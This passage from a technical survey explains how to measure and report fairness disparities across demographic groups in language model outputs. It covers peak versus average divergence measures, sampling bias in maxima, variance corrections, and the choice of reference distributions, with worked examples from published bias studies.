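Peak divergence can be the maximum over prompts, pairs of groups, values of the response feature, or any combination of these. In the invented example below, with three groups (X, Y and Z) and three prompts, a different group stands out on each prompt.

| | X and Y | X and Z | Y and Z | Largest on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
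| Prompt 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average over prompts | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The average of all nine divergences is 0.27. Averaging each pair's divergence over the prompts and then taking the largest result gives a peak of 0.33. Taking the largest divergence on each prompt and then averaging gives 0.40, and the largest single divergence is 0.60. A study could report any of the last three as its "maximum disparity", although the 0.33 reflects a difference between two groups across prompts and the 0.60 comes from a single prompt.

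The peak can also be taken over the response feature, here the kind of job. Between A and D, the rates differ by 0.30 for trades, 0.10 for office jobs and 0.20 for professions, so the peak is 0.30 and comes from the trades. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) takes such a peak for systems with several possible outputs by calculating the min-max ratio for each output and keeping the lowest.

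Han and colleagues recommend that authors report the number of examples in each group and class, the underlying measure, and whether they combine raw scores, gaps or ratios. Authors should also state and justify how they combine results across groups, and then across classes. For language models, they should report the number of prompts too, since a tester can usually add as many as needed and the peak over prompts tends to grow as prompts are added.

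### Measures between the average and the peak

Several measures give large divergences extra weight without depending on a single one. Han and colleagues place many of them on one scale, the generalized mean:

M_p = ((1/N) Σ d_c^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. With p = 2, it is the quadratic mean, or root mean square. When the inputs are each group's gap from the average rate, the quadratic mean is the standard deviation across groups, and its square is the variance. As p grows, the largest values count for more, and in the limit the power mean equals the peak.

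A quantile is the value that a given share of the comparisons do not exceed. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over the worst share of comparisons, such as the worst 10%. A simpler option is to count how many comparisons exceed a threshold. The table applies these measures to total variation in the running example and in two larger sets of groups.

| Measure | A, B, C and D | Six groups like A, plus D | Twenty groups like A, plus D |
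|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Quadratic mean | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Share of pairs above 0.10 | 50% | 29% | 10% |
| 90th percentile | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Peak | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The quantile drops suddenly. With twenty groups like A, slightly fewer than 10% of the pairs include D, so the 90th percentile goes from 0.30 to 0. CVaR falls gradually because it includes everything beyond the cutoff. CVaR is therefore the better choice when a tester is looking for a few badly treated groups and doesn't know how many there are.

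The share of group pairs above a threshold shows how common large differences are, which the peak does not. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) counts the pairs of groups whose simulated attitudes differ by a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.05. The share exceeded 60% for every demographic feature examined, including sex, education and country of birth. The paper treats this as a partial success, because real groups hold different attitudes and a simulation should reproduce them. The result depends on the cutoff, and a pair at 0.05 counts the same as a pair at 0.50.

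For legal cases, *HALF* (2025), a collection of fairness tests for language models, reports both the worst group's deviation from overall performance and the standard deviation across groups. Its summary score for European Court of Human Rights cases uses only the standard deviations, averaged over state, gender and age, so a single badly served group has less influence on a model's ranking. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems, contrasts the maximum gap, which covers only the two groups furthest apart, with the variance, which reflects all groups.

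Another option is to mix an average and a tail measure. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

(1 − κ) × average + κ × CVaR,

where κ is between 0 and 1. This makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose κ and the size of the tail.

### The largest of many noisy values

Estimated divergences are too high even for a single pair, because of sampling noise. Taking the largest of many estimates adds a second upward bias. The observed peak is never below the estimate for the pair that truly differs most. Whenever luck pushes another pair above it, the observed peak is higher still. In symbols,

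E[max d̂_c] ≥ max E[d̂_c],

where d̂_c is the estimate for comparison c.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of refusing any request from each of eight groups, and a tester sends 192 independent prompts per group. The standard error of each measured refusal rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 192), or 2.9 percentage points. The expected range of eight independent normal values is 2.85 standard errors, so the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 8 percentage points on average, even though the model treats all eight groups the same.

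With two groups, a gap of 8 points would be just significant at the 5% level. With eight groups, the gap between the highest and lowest would have to reach about 12 points. With twenty groups that the model treats identically, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 11 points between the highest and lowest. Peak divergence therefore makes a model look worse when the tester examines more groups, even if the model treats the additional groups identically.

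The bias is smaller when one group's true rate differs from the rest. If seven groups have a true refusal rate of 20% and the eighth has 40%, the observed range will average about 24 points instead of the true 20. Most of the excess comes from the lowest of the seven equal groups, which is low partly by luck.

For the same reason, a positive peak is not evidence of a disparity. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) compares the quality of recent models' answers across 24 groups by subtracting the average loss from the loss of the worst group. For Llama 4 Scout, for example, it reports a gap of 0.607 on one measure in consumer finance. Such a gap can never be negative, and it is zero only if all 24 values are identical. The paper nevertheless takes the fact that all its gaps are positive as a sign that the worst group consistently does worse than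 average. The size of a gap can be informative once the tester knows how large it would be by chance. The paper also reports regressions, which are better suited to testing whether the groups differ.

Small groups make the problem worse because their estimates vary more, as *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes. If the true refusal rate is 20%, a group with ten prompts has a 12% chance of showing a rate of 40% or more. The peak will therefore often come from one of the smallest groups. Fairness audits most need to examine these groups, so leaving them out is not a good solution.

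In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, the peak may depend on one person. They studied a system that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, and measured how often it wrongly predicted failure for students who passed. The min-max ratio was about 0.4 when they compared races or genders separately. It fell below 0.04 when they combined the two, with error rates of 0.24% for Asian women and 6.5% for Black men. The published rate for Asian women, 0.002398, matches one error among 417 students. If that is the count, one more error would have raised the ratio by more than half, and one fewer would have made it zero. The high error rate for Black men is much less sensitive to a single error and deserves attention whatever the ratio.

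As with hiring and rejection rates, the ratio depends on which outcome the tester counts. It would be 0.94 if the tester counted correct predictions instead of errors.

One remedy is to split the prompts in half, use the first half to find the pair of groups that differs most, and use the second half to estimate that pair's gap. If all groups are equal, the signed gap in the second half will average zero. The estimate is unbiased for the chosen pair, but the tester may have chosen the wrong pair, and the estimate uses only half the data.

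Another approach is to calculate bounds that hold for many groups at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define a group's disparity as its average result minus a target value. Their methods can flag every group whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, such as 0.05, or bound many groups' disparities at once. They calculate these bounds with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data to estimate how much the results vary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cautions that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. It also criticizes methods that search for badly treated subgroups and then give a yes-or-no verdict based on noisy estimates.

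### A corrected estimate of the variance

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures of disparity across groups, including the max-min difference, the average gap and the variance. Its simulations split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equally sized groups. Every measure overestimated the true disparity on average, and the error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people. A tester who compared 15 age groups with 40 language groups could conclude that a model is less fair across languages, even if the true disparities are equal.

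For most of these measures, there is no simple formula for the bias. The variance is an exception. Let Y_k be the observed rate for group k, σ_k its standard error and K the number of groups. Then

E[observed variance] = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_k².

Sampling noise adds the average squared standard error. A tester can estimate this amount and subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ σ̂_k².

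In the example with eight equal groups, the observed variance averages 0.00083, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. The correction subtracts about the same amount, leaving an estimate near zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower replace negative results with zero, since a true variance can't be negative, but this reintroduces a small upward bias.

This correction works for the estimate itself but fails when the tester uses the bootstrap to calculate an interval around it. The observed rates already contain sampling noise, and each bootstrap sample adds more. The noise in a bootstrap rate Y_k* is therefore almost twice as large, and the amount to subtract becomes the average over groups of

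2Y_k*(1 − Y_k*)/n_k − Y_k*(1 − Y_k*)/n_k²,

where n_k is the number of people in the group. Lum, Zhang and Bower call the result the double-corrected estimator. They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups, which had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
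|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the usual intervals never contained the true value, so an auditor would have reported a statistically significant disparity every time.

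The difference also matters for real data. Lum, Zhang and Bower trained a model on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000, then measured the share of high earners it identified in each race and age group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero. The data therefore could not support a confident conclusion that the disparities existed. They also don't prove that the model treated the groups equally, since the smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

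The correction estimates a group's standard error from the observed rate, so it wrongly assigns zero sampling error to any group with a rate of 0% or 100%. A group with only one member always has such a rate, and other groups often do when the outcome is rare. If a harmful answer never appears in 20 replies to a group, the formula subtracts nothing for that group, although its true rate could easily be 5%.

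The corrected variance can show whether the groups really differ, which is worth establishing before looking for the most extreme one. But it isn't a measure of the peak either, so a tester still won't know how badly the model treats the worst group.

### How many answers a test needs

Ten yes-or-no attributes combine to define 1,024 groups, and twenty define more than a million. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh et al., 2023) calculates how much data a tester needs to detect a disparity among so many groups.

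They start with each group's gap from the average rate:

Δ(g) = |rate for g − average rate|.

The max gap is the largest Δ(g). CVaR at level α is the average of Δ(g) over the worst 1 − α of the groups, using group weights that the auditor chooses. With equal weights on G groups, CVaR equals the average gap at α = 0 and the max gap at α = 1 − 1/G. In the running example, the gaps for recommending a profession are about 0.06 for A and B, 0.01 for C and 0.14 for D. The average gap is 0.07, the average over the worst half is 0.10, and the max gap is 0.14.

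The task is to distinguish a model with no disparity from one with a disparity of at least ε. For the max gap, with G equally common groups, the number of samples must grow in proportion to G/ε². No test on randomly drawn data can avoid this, because any one of the groups could be the only one treated badly. For CVaR with a fixed α, the number grows in proportion to √G/ε², as long as ε is not too small. With a million groups, √G is a thousand. The actual sample sizes also depend on constants that these formulas omit.

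The test checks for variance across groups. The variance is always at least (1 − α) times the squared CVaR, so a large CVaR implies a detectable variance. The test estimates the variance from groups with at least two samples, because when groups have different rates, two results from the same group agree more often than two results from different groups. Among n random samples, the number of pairs from the same group grows with n², so about √G samples are enough to produce some, just as 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely.

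Auditors who can choose which groups to sample can use even fewer samples. They select groups at random and take two samples from each. The number of samples needed then grows with 1/(ε⁴(1 − α)²) and does not depend on G, provided that no group has too much weight. This method suits language models well, because a tester can write a prompt for any group and request as many answers as needed.

The test needs fewer samples because it offers a weaker guarantee. Suppose a model treats 999 groups identically, and its rate for one more group differs by 0.50. The max gap is about 0.50, but the average over the worst 10% of groups is only about 0.005, so the test could easily miss the kind of isolated group that a peak is supposed to reveal. Raising α would fix this, but the required number of samples would grow until the advantage was gone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also designed the test only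 to decide whether the disparity is zero or at least ε, so it does not estimate the disparity's size.

### Language differences in PowerBench

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) compared an observed peak with the one expected by chance. They tested 24 recent models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, on requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. In some requests, the user gains power without taking it from anyone. In others, someone else loses power and the user gains none. In a power grab, the user takes power from another party. The researchers wrote 192 requests of each kind in English and translated them into seven other languages. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

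For each model, the odds ratio compares refusals in the language where it refused most often with refusals in the language where it refused least often. The chance value is the same ratio recalculated after shuffling the languages at random. The observed ratio was 1.99 times its chance value when someone else lost power, 1.70 times for power grabs and 1.48 times when only the user gained. It was 1.65 times for a control set of sensitive requests that shift no one's power, so the language differences are not specific to power. These analyses leave out two models whose Swahili answers were mostly unusable.

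Shuffling the language labels within each request is better here than the earlier calculation for eight groups with 192 independent prompts, because PowerBench uses the same requests in every language. Some requests are more likely to be refused in all languages, and this shared variation cancels when the tester compares languages. If the correlation between languages were 0.75, for example, the expected range at a 20% refusal rate would be about 4 percentage points instead of 8.

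When averaged over the models, refusal rates in the eight languages differed by at most 5 percentage points for any kind of request. The differences mostly canceled out because the languages with higher refusal rates varied from model to model. If one model refuses 30% of requests in Hindi and 10% in French, and another does the reverse, both languages average 20%. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the languages was close to zero, between −0.01 and 0.13 depending on the developers' countries.

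Within a model, however, the ranking of languages by refusal rate was fairly consistent across the different kinds of power request, with an average correlation of 0.50. Random noise would not produce this consistency, so it is stronger evidence of a real difference between languages than the size of the range. Some of the difference may reflect a model's weaker ability in a language rather than a bias against its speakers.

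Someone who uses a single model is exposed to that model's bias, whatever the average over 24 models is. The effect on society depends on how many people use each model. When Martorell and colleagues weighted the models by their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, the odds of refusal for a typical power grab were about 30% higher in Hindi and French than in English. Most of this difference disappeared when they left out GPT-5.6 Luna, which had 40% of the weight.

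In the same study, the researchers measured bias by nationality regardless of its direction. They used absolute values, which are positive even when the differences are random, so they subtracted the value expected by chance. Requests between two neutral countries, where no bias was expected, provide a useful check on this correction. The result was −0.004 for those requests and 0.14 for requests that set the US or its allies against China or its allies.

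### Searching for the worst prompts

So far, the prompts have been fixed in advance. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, instead searched for questions that produce biased answers, in effect looking for a peak over prompts. The search starts with a few handwritten questions, and a language model writes variations of them. The model under test answers each question three times for every group, such as men and women, and another language model rates the answers. The program keeps the questions that reveal the most bias, changes or replaces others, and devotes more of the next round to topics that produced high scores. It also reserves some questions for new topics so that the search doesn't stay in one area.

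A question's score, called its fitness, is

B × (1 − R/5) × (1 − A/5) × (1 − r/2).

B is the strength of the bias, R is how relevant the group is to the question, and A is how openly the answer acknowledges the bias. All three run from 1 to 5. The last term halves the score if the difference comes from a refusal (r = 1). The relevance term matters because a search for differences alone would soon find questions that should have different answers, such as requests for sex-specific medical advice.

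Staab and colleagues ran the search on five models, then removed questions that were unclear, were too similar to others or openly asked for different treatment. The final collection, CAB, has 145 questions about sex, 128 about race and 135 about religion. They used it to test nine other models. In one question, a company's co-founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% and final decision-making authority for a male user, but an equal split and a collaborative role for a female user.

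GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest scores, and no model averaged above 1. The paper gives the range of scores as 0 to 5, but the published formula has a maximum of 3.2. The formula also gives 0.64 to an answer with the lowest bias rating if the group is irrelevant and the answer doesn't mention bias. An average below 1 is therefore hard to interpret, though the scores can still rank the models.

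More than 65% of the questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. This figure is also a peak, taken over models, and it grows with the number of models tested. If each model gave a biased answer to 11% of the questions, independently of the others, at least one model would give a biased answer on 65% of the questions.

A search can overestimate or underestimate the true peak. It may overstate the bias of the questions it selects, because some scored high by luck, especially with only three answers per group. Collecting new answers to the same questions can correct this, and the nine models in the final test did not influence the selection. But the search may also have missed worse questions, since it can't cover every possible prompt.

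The CAB results are consistent with those of Eloundou and colleagues, who found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Their figure is an average over what users ask, while CAB consists of questions selected because they elicit biased answers. A developer can use CAB to find problems but not to estimate how many users encounter them. When Staab and colleagues replaced explicit group labels with typical names, the scores fell by about 40%, so even for these questions the bias depends on how clearly the prompt signals the group.

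### The case for reporting the peak

The moral argument for the peak is that the worst-off group should have priority. Ghosh and colleagues base their worst-case comparisons on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. In an average, good treatment of many groups can offset bad treatment of one, but someone who gets poor career advice because of their group is not helped when the model treats twenty other groups alike.

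The peak over pairs also has a practical advantage, because adding groups can't lower it. A developer can lower an average by adding groups that the model already treats the same, as in the example where it fell from 0.158 to 0.086.

Leaving out groups or merging them can lower the peak divergence. If C and D are equally large and the tester combines them, their joint row is 0.375, 0.45 and 0.175. The peak total variation then falls from 0.30 to 0.175, although the model has not changed. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all Black men and white women pass a test, and all Black women and white men fail. With equal numbers in each group, pass rates do not differ by race or by gender, but the largest gap between the four race-gender groups is 100 percentage points.

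Finer divisions reveal such cases but also produce smaller groups and noisier peaks. A tester can always add another attribute, so there is no natural place to stop. Lum, Zhang and Bower point out that a measure of disparity can't show whether the tester chose the right groups. The same model could have a peak of 0.10 over four broad groups and 0.20 over 200 narrow ones.

Another objection is that the peak is unstable. In the example with eight equal groups, each of the 28 pairs is equally likely to produce the peak, so a second audit will probably identify a different pair. A developer who tried to fix the peak after every audit would be responding to noise. Lum, Zhang and Bower warn that training a model to reduce an exaggerated disparity may make it less accurate for every group. This is a reason to confirm a peak with new data before acting on it, but not to ignore it.

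The last objection is that a developer can reduce the peak by treating other groups worse, which philosophers call leveling down. If the model gave A and B the same row as C, the peak would fall from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average from 0.158 to 0.125. Members of A and B would get fewer recommendations for professions, and members of D would gain nothing. If all four groups got D's row, both numbers would be zero.

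The objection applies to any measure of gaps, including the average, and it exposes a weakness in the appeal to Rawls. His principle concerns how well off the worst-off group is, not how far it is behind the others. Han and colleagues likewise recommend raw scores for those who prioritize the worst-performing group, and gaps or ratios for those concerned with equality between groups. In the running example, assuming that a profession is the better recommendation, the raw score to report is D's rate of 0.10. Leveling down would leave that rate unchanged, so publishing it next to the peak would show that the lower divergence had not helped the members of D.

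## The candidate reference distributions for a fair model

The model recommends a profession to members of D at a rate of 0.10. Measures of the gap between groups don't determine what that rate should be. To judge one group's answers, a tester needs a reference distribution, and researchers use several.

The choice of reference distribution can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the total variation distance from A's row (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) and D's row (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) to each of three references. The no-group answer is the model's reply to a prompt without a group cue, and the example assumes it equals A's row. The employment shares are also invented.

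| Reference | Trade, office job, profession | Distance for A | Distance for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| No-group answer | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Employment shares of each group | A: 0.15, 0.45, 0.40; D: 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The model's answers to D are further from the first two references than its answers to A are. The order reverses under the third reference, mainly because the model recommends too few professions to A.

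The references also require different changes to the model. To match the uniform distribution, the model would have to recommend professions to 33% of D instead of 10%, and to match the no-group answer, to 30%. To match the employment shares, it would leave D at 10% and raise A from 30% to 40%. The total variation between A and D would still be 0.30, but the model would recommend professions to members of A four times as often as to members of D, instead of three times.

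The uniform distribution and the no-group answer are the same for both groups. Groups that match a shared reference R also match each other, because

TV(A, D) ≤ TV(A, R) + TV(D, R).

A score of zero for every group therefore implies parity. The employment shares differ between A and D, so a model that matches them reproduces that difference.

### Parity between groups

Parity uses the other groups' answers as the reference, so a score of zero means all groups have the same distribution. Most studies that use counterfactual pairs rely on parity, often without naming it.

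In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write 200-word descriptions of people. The prompt gave either a name, such as Juan, or a label, such as "a Hispanic man", and asked for the person's politics, religion and other attributes. For each of gender, ethnicity and age, the researchers found the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between any two groups, then averaged the three peaks. When names signaled the group, GPT-4o mini scored 0.373 for politics and 9.157 for religion. The exact size of the second figure means little, since it may depend on how the study handled answers that never appeared for some groups, but the model clearly varied religion between groups much more than politics.

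The main objection to parity is that it requires the groups' distributions to match but doesn't restrict what the shared distribution is. GPT-4o mini scored well on politics because it described almost everyone as liberal. If it had described everyone that way, it would have scored zero, the best possible result. Parity can also be the wrong target where the facts differ between groups.

### A uniform distribution

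A uniform reference gives every possible answer the same share, so a score of zero means the model uses all of them equally often. HELM, a large collection of language model tests that Stanford researchers published in 2022, counts the words associated with each group in a model's text and compares the counts with an equal split.

Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues also chose a uniform reference for their study of job recommendations by country and gender. They sorted the recommended jobs into 22 categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In such a study, "uniform" can mean that the jobs are spread evenly over the categories, or that each category has as many recommendations for "he" as for "she" and for other pronouns. The second meaning is close to parity, since the researchers sent the same number of prompts for each pronoun.

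Two of their models rank differently under the two meanings. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with further training on Basque, spread its recommendations more evenly over the categories than Llama 3 8B Instruct did. But some of Latxa's categories contained hardly any recommendations for "she", while Llama 3 kept a steady gender ratio in all of them. The researchers had expected Latxa to associate jobs less with gender, because Basque has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. But when the friend's current country was the US, Latxa deviated up to four times as much from a uniform gender distribution as the original Llama 2 did.

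The main objection, which Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues raise themselves, is that a society may not need as many architects and engineers as teachers, and that the right mix of jobs may differ between countries. They add that the best response may be to ask about the person's qualifications before recommending anything.

A uniform reference also depends on how the tester divides the answers. In the running example, the uniform reference gives professions a share of one third. If the tester split professions into medicine, law and engineering, each of the five resulting categories would get a fifth, and professions would have to make up 60% of recommendations. An equal split between men and women is less arbitrary in this respect, because the tester doesn't have to invent the categories.

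### Population and occupational statistics

Another approach is to compare a model's output with official statistics. A score of zero then means that the output reproduces the population as it is, including any inequality.

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored the same models against both an even gender split (the normative reference) and official figures (the descriptive reference). They gave early fill-in-the-blank models sentences that named an occupation and left a blank for a gendered word, such as "she" or "the uncle", then compared the probabilities of female and male words. An occupation matches the normative reference if each gender gets between 45% and 55%. It matches the descriptive reference if the model places it in the same category as the national statistics (mostly female, mostly male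 or balanced). Each score is the percentage of occupations that match, so here zero is the worst possible score.

The table shows the model with the best normative score and the model with the best descriptive score in each country.

| Country | Model | Matches an even split | Matches official figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | CamemBERT | 10.46% | 34.10% |
| France | BARThez | 6.45% | 37.08% |
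| Norway | NB-BERT | 18.55% | 36.50% |
| Norway | NB-BERT Large | 11.35% | 40.90% |
| UK | BERT | 18.05% | 35.33% |
| UK | BERT Large | 13.73% | 40.43% |
| US | BERT | 17.25% | 43.29% |
| US | BERT Large | 12.46% | 48.88% |

In all four countries, the smaller BERT model comes closer to an even split and the larger one comes closer to the labor market, so a developer's choice between them would depend on the reference distribution.

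The descriptive scores overstate how well the models reflect the labor market. RoBERTa Large scored 0.00% against an even split and 34.56% against the UK figures, slightly below the smaller BERT's 35.33%. All of RoBERTa Large's matches came from mostly female occupations. A model that associated every occupation with women would produce the same pattern, so the 34.56% is no evidence that RoBERTa Large reflects the labor market at all.

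Population statistics can also serve as a reference for who appears in a model's writing. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 short texts from five models of 2023. The prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work and in personal relationships, without mentioning race or gender. The researchers estimated race from the characters' first names and calculated a representation ratio:

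R = share of characters in the group / share of the population in the group.

A ratio of 1 means the group appears as often as it does in the population, and 0 means it never appears. White characters had median ratios of 1.25 to 1.34, depending on the setting. The medians for other races ranged from 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work, to 0.66, for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander characters in the same setting.

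The estimates for these last two groups rely on names from Wikipedia and are less certain than the rest. For the other groups, the researchers linked names to race through Florida voter records, in which 63.9% of people are White, compared with 59.3% in the census. Names drawn at random from those records would give White characters a ratio of 1.08, which explains part, but not most, of the excess.

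A model can match a group's share of the population and still portray that group badly. When the prompt described a star student helping a struggling one, the name Maria appeared 13,580 times as the struggling student and 364 times as the star. Sarah appeared 5,939 times as the struggling student and 10,925 times as the star. Adding more stories with Maria as the struggling student could improve the representation ratio for Latina characters. Shieh and colleagues therefore also measured how often each group had the subordinate role compared with the dominant one. A ratio of 1 means equal shares.

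Wang and colleagues compared their models' descriptions with US surveys as well as with each other. For each group and attribute, such as the share of Hispanic people who are Christian, they tested whether the model's figure differed significantly from the survey figure. Their deviation score is the share of these tests with a significant difference. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results when names signaled the group.

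| Attribute | Divergence between groups | Deviation from US figures |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.373 | 0.972 |
| Religion | 9.157 | 0.347 |

The model appears fairer on politics than on religion when the baseline is parity, but less fair when the baseline is population statistics. This is because it called nearly everyone liberal, which treats the groups alike but is far from the actual distribution of political views in the US.

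The low score for religion is less convincing, because a deviation score of zero can mean that the sample was too small to detect a deviation. Each ethnic and age group had only 50 descriptions. If 1% of a group belongs to some religion, a perfectly accurate model would have a 61% chance of never mentioning it in 50 descriptions. A model that never mentions small religions can therefore pass many of these tests. With enough descriptions, almost any model would fail nearly all of them, because even tiny errors would be statistically significant.

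How a prompt asks for information can reverse the direction of the error. In the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, fewer than 3% of romantic couples were not heterosexual, well below the population figure. Wang and colleagues asked their models to state each person's sexual orientation, and the models assigned minority orientations far too often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described none of the people with Hispanic names as heterosexual. The two studies used different models, but the prompt probably matters too, because asking for an orientation may suggest to the model that the orientation is noteworthy.

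The main objection to population statistics is that they reflect the effects of past discrimination. If employers have kept a group out of the professions, a model that matches the employment figures will steer members of that group away from the professions again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on real data alone may amplify societal bias. The tester also has to choose a population. All of Wang and colleagues' reference figures are for the US, although people elsewhere use the same models.

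### The answer to a prompt that names no group

A tester can also use the model's own answer to a prompt without a group cue as the baseline. A score of zero then means adding the cue changes nothing. In *DiFair-LLM*, Cohen-Inger, Zaady and colleagues (2025) measured how far the meaning of eight models' answers moved from this baseline and ranked the groups by distance. They found minimal disparities for gender but significant ones for age and ethnicity, especially for older adults and some non-Caucasian groups.

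Comparing each group with the no-group answer reveals effects that a comparison between groups would miss. In *The Biased Samaritan*, Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues (2025) asked ten models how likely a person was to help someone in 103 everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 100. They described the person by race, gender or age, or simply as a "person". Gemini 1.5 Flash rated African Americans 11.2 points above the unspecified person and White people 0.7 points above. GPT-4 Turbo rated African Americans 5.9 points below the unspecified person and White people 7.6 points below. The first gap alone would look like a bias against African Americans, although the model rated them higher than White people. Much of the drop seems to come from mentioning race at all.

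The main objection is that the "neutral" prompt may imply a default group. If the model responds to "person" as it would to "White man", the cue "White man" will change its output little and other cues will change it more, so groups far from the default will look like deviations. In the running example, A scores zero because the no-group answer equals A's row. If it equaled D's row instead, D would score zero and A would score 0.30, although the model would treat both groups as before.

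Several studies find such defaults. Fagan and colleagues found that ratings for White, male and middle-aged people were the least likely to differ significantly from those for an unspecified person. Ratings for men differed in three of the ten models. Ratings for women averaged 1.8 points higher than those for the unspecified person, and ratings for non-binary people averaged 6.7 points higher. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund examined stories in Swedish and English and found that models often treat dominant identities as the default.

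However, a small distance from the no-group answer is only indirect evidence of a default. Developers may have trained their models to describe minorities favorably, as Fagan and colleagues suggest, which could raise the ratings for minorities without changing those for White people and men. The stories from *Laissez-Faire Harms* are more direct evidence, because the models had to supply the characters. Between 71.0% and 84.1% of the characters were White, depending on the model and setting.

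The default also varies between models and questions. In Wang and colleagues' study, Cohere's Command R+ described 60% of White people and 16% of Hispanic people as conservative when the prompt stated their race, and 20% of people when it gave no race. On this question, the default was much closer to the answer for Hispanic people than to the answer for White people. Testers therefore can't assume that the default is White and correct for it. They have to compare the no-group answer with every group's answer and also report the distances between groups.

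Some researchers deliberately use the default as the reference. *Marked Personas* (2023) compares descriptions of groups that people usually mark with a word, such as women or Black people, with descriptions of unmarked groups to find the words that distinguish them. In the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, these words tended to present non-White and non-male people as exotic or different. Researchers can use the unmarked group this way to find stereotypes without treating its description as the fair one.

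### The recorded opinions of each human group

Researchers often compare a model's answers with survey responses when the model answers as a member of some group, or when they want to know whose views it reflects. A divergence score of zero means that the model gives each answer as often as the people in that group do.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed how such comparisons can mislead. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the answer labels. Many models favored the answer labeled "A", regardless of its content. To remove this effect, the researchers averaged the results over different answer orders.

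After this adjustment, models without instruction training gave almost uniform answers to every question, including a person's sex, where the population is split almost evenly, and whether the person had given birth in the past year, where most people answer no. Instruction-trained models varied more, but all 43 models were closer on average to a uniform distribution than to the US population or that of any state. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

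A model with uniform answers will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose it answers yes half the time, while 55% of one group and 90% of another say yes. The model's total variation distance is 0.05 from the first group and 0.40 from the second, although its answers reflect neither group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier concluded that models without instruction training were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, moderate politics, or a Protestant or Catholic faith. Among the income, political and religious groups, these groups' answers were closest to uniform. Testers can detect the problem by reporting each model's distance from a uniform distribution alongside its distance from the human groups.

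The models in that study are now old, and newer work has found a different failure. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) collected 500 answers from Phi-3 Mini, a small model, to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values. They compared these with the answers of ten human groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The model's answers varied less than people's. When the prompt told it to answer as a member of a group, its answers varied even less for every group, and it often gave the same answer every time. A version that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts from each group often gave answers that varied more than the real group's.

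These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. A model that always picks the first answer gives the same answer every time if the order is fixed, but its answers are uniformly distributed when averaged over all orders. A near-uniform average can therefore mean that the model is ignoring the question's content rather than that it is undecided. The newer study covers only one small model, so it can't show how the leading models of 2026 answer surveys.

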